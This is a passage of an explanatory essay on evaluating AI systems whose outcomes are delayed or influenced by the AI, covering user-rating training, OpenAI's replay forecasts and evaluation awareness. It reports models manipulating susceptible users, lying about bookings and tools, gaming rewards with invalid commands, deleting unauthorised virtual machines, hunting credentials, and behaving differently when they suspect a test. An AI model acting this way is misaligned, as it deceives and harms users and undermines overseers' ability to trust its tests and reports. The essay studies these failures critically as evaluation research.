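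The bias can also make the same model look better than it is, depending on which outcome the hospital records. If the hospital counts a patient as having sepsis whenever a doctor orders antibiotics, an alarm that persuades a doctor to order them will be counted as correct, even if the patient never had an infection.

Retraining can carry the error into the next version of the model. The hospital's records will include many patients who had clear danger signs but recovered because the alarm brought them early treatment. A model retrained on those records may give similar patients lower scores, and staff would then treat fewer of them in time. This could happen at a hospital that used version 1 of Epic's model and now trains version 2 on its own patients, if its staff acted on the old alarms.

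Chatbots can influence the outcome in the same way. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan that offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients when they booked an appointment, and recorded the diagnoses, prescriptions and tests that followed. The researchers point out that the chatbot may shift the balance of authority between doctor and patient. If the chatbot convinces a patient that they have a stomach ulcer, the patient may describe their symptoms accordingly, and the doctor may agree. Anyone who then compared the chatbot's suggestion with the doctor's diagnosis would find a match, partly because the chatbot had influenced the diagnosis.

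Random assignment avoids this problem if the researchers compare the two groups' outcomes rather than measure how often the AI was right. In the Swedish trial, radiologists acted on the AI's advice, but every woman could still get an interval cancer, and the researchers counted those cancers in both groups. A hospital could do the same by showing the sepsis alarm for a random half of its patients and comparing how many died in each half. Doctors may reasonably object to hiding a warning they believe in, so the trial is easier to run before the hospital introduces the alarm and staff come to rely on it.

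### Hurricane forecasts

A forecast of a hurricane's path has none of these problems. The forecast doesn't affect where the storm goes, and within five days forecasters can compare every forecast with the actual path. They can score several models on the same storm, so a model can't look better because it had easier cases. A model also can't use information from after the forecast, because forecasters publish its prediction before the storm arrives.

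These conditions let forecasters confirm quickly that AI had improved on older methods. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in live use during the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did. The 30% figure is based on the limited number of storms in part of one season, so it may change as more storms occur.

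Even with storm forecasts, only the predicted path and strength are easy to check. If an accurate forecast persuades a town to evacuate, few people die, but forecasters have the same problem as the hospital with its sepsis alarm, because to know how many lives the better forecast saved, they would have to know how many people would have stayed home with the old one.

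## Experiments on learning from user ratings

Hardly anyone checks afterwards whether a chatbot's advice was right. The company mostly sees how users react within seconds or minutes, and it can train its next model to get better reactions. OpenAI did this when it added a reward for thumbs-up clicks to the training of its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Researchers have since studied what models learn from such training, using real users or language models that simulate them.

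Few messages get any reaction. The Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated 0.6% of turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, add a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Written praise is also rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25% of users' messages.

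Nam and colleagues got more feedback by looking for praise and annoyance in the developers' next messages. They used a language model to classify these messages, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of a hand-checked sample. Developers who wrote more negative messages over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

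In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how badly training on user reactions could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A second language model simulated all the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process with new conversations. Their training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which is the kind of feedback that thumbs buttons provide.

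The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful and liked being encouraged, so the model encouraged them. When a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling the pharmacy's medication, the model called the plan "clever".
- **Bookings:** The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
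- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the simulation it always turned out to be pleasant, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Politics:** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, even extreme ones.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

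Not every real user would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so, and described those users to the model as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy maximises ratings, because the other 98% would have rated harmful replies lower.

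The model could also target susceptible users when they had no such obvious label. In one variant, both kinds of user started with identical descriptions, so the model had to infer from the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. A harmful reply raises the average rating only when the user is likely enough to be susceptible. For example, if it gains 3 rating points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else, that likelihood must be more than two thirds.

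Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it made the problem harder to spot. The model stopped making false claims about bookings, which users would have discovered, and instead nudged people away from booking at all.

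Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. After training, the models often scored about the same as before on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and in the 2% case there was no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on these benchmarks could have wrongly concluded that its safeguard had worked.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that happens in real products. The researchers chose what the simulated users liked, and they acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic. They also had a rating for every conversation, whereas real ratings are rare and erratic. But rarity alone offers little protection at a large service. If users rate 2% of ten million daily conversations, a susceptible 2% of users would still supply 4,000 rated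 conversations a day, assuming they rate as often as everyone else.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Later studies of real users found milder versions of the problem. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to get hearts, the reward model's offline predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live A/B tests.

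Meta then used the predicted hearts as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. It compared three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

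The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which Meta had trained on the preferences of paid reviewers, so it doesn't show directly that users got less help. The goodbyes are easier to interpret, because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

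The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million messages. About 21,000 more messages per million contained "bye", or roughly 74 for every additional heart. Many of those goodbyes may have been appropriate, but the reward clearly changed far more conversations than those in which users showed they were pleased.

Meta had a reason to choose hearts, since users who gave them to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that extra hearts make anyone return. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they want to explore next.

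Ratings of Claude give some support to Williams and colleagues' concern that people may reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and flag those that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. For example, a chatbot might write all of someone's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged. The flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average.

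This doesn't prove that people prefer harmful replies. The classifier flagged only potential harm, so some users may have received good advice. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. We can learn more from the exceptions. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it wrote, and often said they regretted it. The share was above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed the harm.

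Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of reward model that companies use in training. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the reward model to select the best one. Selecting from more replies neither increased nor reduced the share of selected replies that encouraged unhealthy reliance on Claude. Companies train on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings may do less damage in practice than in Williams and colleagues' simulation, though this reward model didn't correct the problem.

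### Code that users accept or reject

The code editor Cursor trains on live reactions more directly than most products. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing a suggestion earns on average:

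0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the user would probably reject it. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

That is a benefit, but acceptance is weak evidence that the code will still work next month. GitHub also tracks how much accepted text programmers keep, and reports that its newer Copilot model increased that amount by 20%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion.

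Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, and can release a retrained version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are not an independent check.

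Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

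Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to discover with real users than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when a coding agent stops writing code, but less reassuring when it writes code with a security hole, which the user may accept and keep. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also more useful, because users will be judging finished work.

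### Rating the advice after seeing the result

If immediate ratings are misleading, a company could ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid the wait by simulating what would happen after the conversation and showing raters the result.

In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three models, none of which has 8K, but the customer can't. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that two of them have 8K, and a customer who believes it will buy one and leave happy. If raters learn that the television isn't 8K before they rate the chatbot, the false claim earns a bad rating. A chatbot trained on these later ratings says that none of the televisions has 8K.

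Liang and colleagues score the true benefit as −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the purchase meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In the training experiments, language models played both the customers and the raters. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 real people, who made imaginary purchases.

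| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real people: rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

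An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, but they still gave almost perfect ratings. Real people gave lower ratings, and an A/B test that collected only their immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, even though one led to almost three times as much regret.

The method works because the chatbot can't influence the simulated result by what it says. The simulation takes the resolution from the product's specifications, so praising the television doesn't improve it. Liang and colleagues also show mathematically how much a rating based on part of the outcome can miss. When comparing two chatbots, the error is at most:

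γ^(N+1) × (best − worst) / (1 − γ)

N is the number of later steps the rater has seen, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and "best" and "worst" are the best and worst possible results of a single step. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 times the range between them if the rater sees no later steps, and about 0.4 times that range if the rater sees 30.

A television's resolution is unusually easy to simulate because it is already listed in a table. To simulate whether a business plan will succeed, a company would need a model that can predict the business's future, and the ratings would be only as good as those predictions. The human study is good evidence that ratings change once people learn the result, but it doesn't show that simulated results would improve advice whose consequences nobody can look up.

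### Corrections that automatic judges overlook

Users also give feedback by saying what is wrong, which can be much more useful than a heart. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback, but did not train the models on that feedback.

In one test, the researchers planted the errors themselves and used a model to generate the feedback. For example, they changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database into one to delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of these errors without feedback and 96% with it. In another test, feedback from real conversations raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89%, and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 26% to 53%. On the planted errors, even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong, much like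 a thumbs-down, raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

Earlier researchers had found such feedback too noisy to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the way those researchers measured improvement may be at fault. They took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. With real conversations, it chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Some of the other results were ties, but a company using this judge would still have missed much of the improvement. The judge seemed to rate changes in style above corrections of substance.

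The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model also checked whether the revision did what the user asked, but users can be wrong, and if someone "corrects" a true statement, a judge that prefers the original answer is right. For planted errors, the researchers knew the right answer, and agreement with reviewers was much better (0.81). The judge chose the corrected answer in 55% of Gemini's planted-error cases and 81% of Qwen's.

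These results are compatible with Williams and colleagues' findings, because the two teams used feedback differently. When a user points out that a command would delete every account, somebody can check that, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased. A model trained to get as many thumbs-ups as possible can do so by being pleasant. Companies can learn a lot from users' corrections, but they need to check that the corrections are true and that their judge can recognise the better answer.

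## Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

User feedback on a new model arrives only after its release. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, aims to show earlier how a model will behave in everyday use. OpenAI replays real conversations with the unreleased model, counts the faults in the new replies, and after the release checks whether those faults are as common in live traffic. A benchmark score can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict how often anything will happen.

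### How a replay works

The method comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (Williams also led the earlier experiments with simulated users who could be manipulated). It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model answer that message, using software as close as possible to the live service.
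3. Run an automated search of the answers for kinds of fault that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new fault to the list, fix the grader's instructions, and count how often each fault occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model.

For example, a customer might have told the help desk that their connection drops every evening, been advised to restart the router, and replied "did that, still drops". The company would cut the conversation there and have the new assistant answer that last message. The company doesn't have to invent test questions, and the sample contains vague, impatient and misspelt messages in the same proportions as real traffic.

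Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer. The team left out business customers, people who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chats.

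### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

For the earlier models, the researchers made their predictions after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model had been live for about six weeks. They first looked at the live results the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the predictions to them.

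OpenAI usually compares models on harmful content using a set of hard prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Across the three newer releases, the live rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, including all 7 that the hard prompts predicted correctly. Three of the other five concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed any hard prompt, so that test could not show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance.

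A simpler way to forecast is to assume that the new model will have the same fault rates as the old one. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
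| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay's best result was for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the live counts. The replay scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence that it was the better forecast). This score gives common faults more weight. The replay fell furthest behind on fabricated facts, and its average would have been better than the no-change assumption's if that category were excluded.

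Some of OpenAI's other figures sound better than they are for the same reason. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and live rates (on a logarithmic scale). But harassment is always far more common than extremism, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the live rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the no-change assumption is also typically off by a factor of 1.5, and it correlates with the live rates at 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay.

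Williams and colleagues reply that the replay beat a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a reasonable point, since companies mainly want to hear about changes. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on faults selected because they did. A company would want to know how far it can trust a predicted change. For eight faults, the replay predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would differ from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) rose when the replay had predicted a fall, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

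Comparing one simulation with another avoids some of these mistakes. The replay found 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Because the replay underestimated both rates, the apparent fall from 56.0 to 36.5 almost disappears when both figures come from replays. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, compares models this way.

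Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their analysis. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the hard prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The corrections weakened the case for their method, and they published the figures from every stage. Their final comparison of predicted rates still favours the replay over the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but they say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The Decoder was less careful in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, which gives the 12 out of 13 as "92 percent" and leaves out the comparison with unchanged rates.

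### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error was for a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had run a search. Someone who asks for the monthly payment on a loan might believe the answer came from a bank's website.

Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated search found the fault. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before the release, even though no earlier model had behaved this way. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the method has succeeded once, in hindsight, on a fairly common fault.

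For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, about a third of the live rate.

A forecast can miss because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay is an imperfect copy of the live system. To tell these apart, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

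forecast / live rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / live rate)

GPT-5.4 writes all the answers. The first ratio compares two replays on the same software, so it differs from 1 only if the conversations have changed or by chance. The second ratio uses the same conversations and changes only the system.

If the replay had copied the live system perfectly, its error for any fault would have been at most a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the imperfect copy must account for a factor of at least 8. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the fault would have appeared in the replay at most about 4 times per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between the replay software and the software serving users, and they have since changed the replay software.

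The two errors can also cancel. For example, a help desk's replay might use a map of network outages that always loads, while the live map often fails, so the replay shows half as many wrong answers as it should. If the replayed conversations also contain twice as many difficult cases as next month's, the forecast could be exactly right. The company would trust the forecast, but the next one might be badly wrong.

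Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period, but they now think the most recent weeks would have been a better choice. The typical fault's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt and other settings, so users' habits may be steadier than the weekly rates suggest.

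By July, OpenAI was using replays routinely. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the user or developer intended). The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, showed no calculator hacking, but given the earlier miss, this is only mildly reassuring without live figures. The replay also predicted 40% more prohibited sexual content than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called such changes significant at a 10% threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some may be false alarms.

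The same report does not show how accurate the previous forecasts were, because OpenAI had changed its software too much to compare GPT-5.5's live rates fairly with its April predictions. OpenAI promised to make that comparison a priority in future. The fifth step sets this method apart from an ordinary test, but a company that improves its software before every release can easily end up never doing it.

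### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Evaluation awareness could distort any pre-release forecast, because a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested will look safer in tests than it is in use. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 could tell it was being tested. They gave a separate copy of the model each finished conversation and asked whether the conversation came from real use or a test. They also had monitoring models read GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

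| Source of the task | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

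The replays look almost exactly like real use by the first measure and similar to it by the other two. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The figures near 100% show that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them while working on them. On the AIME problems, the detector was almost always right, yet the model's reasoning seldom mentioned grading. The tests for scheming and cheating are more worrying because the model's reasoning often mentioned who might be checking, and the monitors judged that this affected its decisions more than in the replays.

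### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text, but a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. If the unreleased model could act on real systems, it might also do the damage that the company is trying to predict, such as deleting someone's data.

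OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to generate the tools' responses. If the agent asks to run a program, the simulator returns what the program would probably have printed. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task, including any tools that had failed
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
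- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

To measure realism, GPT-5.4 compared two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and chose which it thought was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had all four aids. Random guessing would give 50%.

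A poor judge may miss a difference, though the researchers did alternate between improving the simulator and the judge. In later tests with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated endings won only about 42% of the time. The real and simulated endings also came from different agents, so the agents' habits, rather than the fake tools, may have affected the judge's choices. As a more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in its real work.

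OpenAI has since used the method on two newer models. In July, the replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

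In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Sol and its successor, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the two models were equally risky, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10, so the improvement on these tasks is very probably real. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

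But Astra seemed to suspect a test more often. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That helps, but it doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down. The same report says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI can't assume that a replay realistic enough to convince GPT-5.2 will also convince its successors.

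### Public conversations for outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

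*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the fullest account, reporting tests of five OpenAI models on 19 kinds of fault. The correlation between the WildChat forecasts and the live rates was 0.65. Nineteen out of twenty forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect that a rate has doubled. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking did show up in the WildChat tests, at a similar rate to live use.

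The forecasts were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. The researchers report errors about 37 times as large as for the other faults, but an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight faults that includes all six. The larger figure therefore probably reflects a few extreme misses and a different way of averaging. Weaker forecasts for these faults are unsurprising, because two thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, which gives the chatbot no opportunity to lie about a tool.

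Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without reading its chain of thought.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Both methods may be measuring the general quality of a model's answers rather than its behaviour when the stakes are high. The researchers concede that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so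 this does little to rule out bias.

### Faults that appear after the next answer

A replay tests only one answer from the new model. The user's next message in the record responded to the old model's answer, so OpenAI discards it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, which did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting faults that a grader can see in a single answer, and many problems that disappoint users take longer to appear.

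A grader checking help desk replies would see nothing wrong with a polite suggestion to restart the router. A replay can't show that the connection drops again nine days later, because the records show only what happened to customers who got the old advice. To find that out, the company has to follow customers who get the new advice.

The replay would have been more useful for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Flattery is visible in a single answer, so OpenAI could have replayed a few thousand ordinary conversations, had the grader measure how often the new model flattered users, and weighed the result against the good A/B test. Somebody would still have had to think of flattery, or the automated search would have had to find it. The method would have helped Anthropic less, because most of its faults arose in the live servers or in Claude Code, which a replay of conversations before release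 doesn't reproduce.

The choice of faults also limits what OpenAI learns about usefulness. An answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If the model gives a wrong drug dose and its reasoning doesn't indicate the error, the grader records nothing, although the error is just as harmful to the patient. None of the 20 categories measures whether ordinary answers are correct. OpenAI says that the same technique could estimate any property of a model's answers. A company could have a grader check replayed answers for factual errors, at least where it can look up the facts.

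Any such estimate depends on the grader, and OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade both the replayed answers that produce the forecast and the live answers used to check it. If the grader misses half of all cases of concealed uncertainty, real rates of 200 in the replay and 240 in live use will be measured as 100 and 120, and the forecast will seem as accurate as it would with a perfect grader. The comparison after release therefore tests whether the replay resembles live use, but it can't show whether the grader is right.

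Williams and colleagues say they used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports. But the GPT-5.6 report says that the grader for fabricated facts is less precise, and the graders for several categories work only as long as models write out their reasoning. People could grade a random sample of the replayed and live answers, without being told which is which, to measure how much the graders miss.

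## Evaluation designs for outcomes that arrive late or rarely

A company can check for late or rare outcomes in several ways, or it can try to predict a late result from early ones.

### Long holdouts

Comparing customers on the new version with a holdout group is the most direct way to discover that a gain fades or reverses, as it did in some of the long platform experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A company that prefers to predict long-term effects still needs a few such experiments to check its predictions.

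The holdout can be fairly small. To detect the hypothetical fall from 79.4% to 76.4% in lasting solutions, an even split needs about 2,900 customers in each group. A 5% holdout needs about 1,500 customers on the old version, because the other group is so large that it adds hardly any noise to the comparison. The larger drawbacks are that engineers must keep the old version running and that customers in the holdout get worse service for months if the new version is better.

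Companies often keep updating the new version in the meantime. After ten updates, the comparison shows only their combined effect, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of individual updates as an unsolved problem. A holdout also can't reveal a fault that harms both groups equally, such as a bad server that handles both versions.

A holdout can also mislead when customers use a product with each other. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work between two people only if neither is in the holdout. If the holdout contains 20% of users, everyone else loses the feature with about a fifth of their contacts, so an uncorrected comparison understates the effect of a full launch.

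### Expert audits of randomly chosen uses

A network engineer reading a conversation can recognise a wrong diagnosis that the customer accepted. The company has to choose the conversations at random, since those that customers rate or complain about are not typical. If engineers read 2,000 of a million conversations and find wrong answers in 2% of the sample, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

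An automatic grader can reduce the number of conversations engineers need to read, even if it often errs. The grader in the earlier example, which misses a fifth of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of the right ones, would flag about 45,000 of the million conversations. If the engineers read 500 of those and 1,500 unflagged ones, and the company weights each group's result by the group's share of all conversations, the margin of error falls to about 0.4 points. Without the grader, the engineers would have to read about 5,600 randomly chosen conversations to get the same margin. The method works only if every conversation has some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance.

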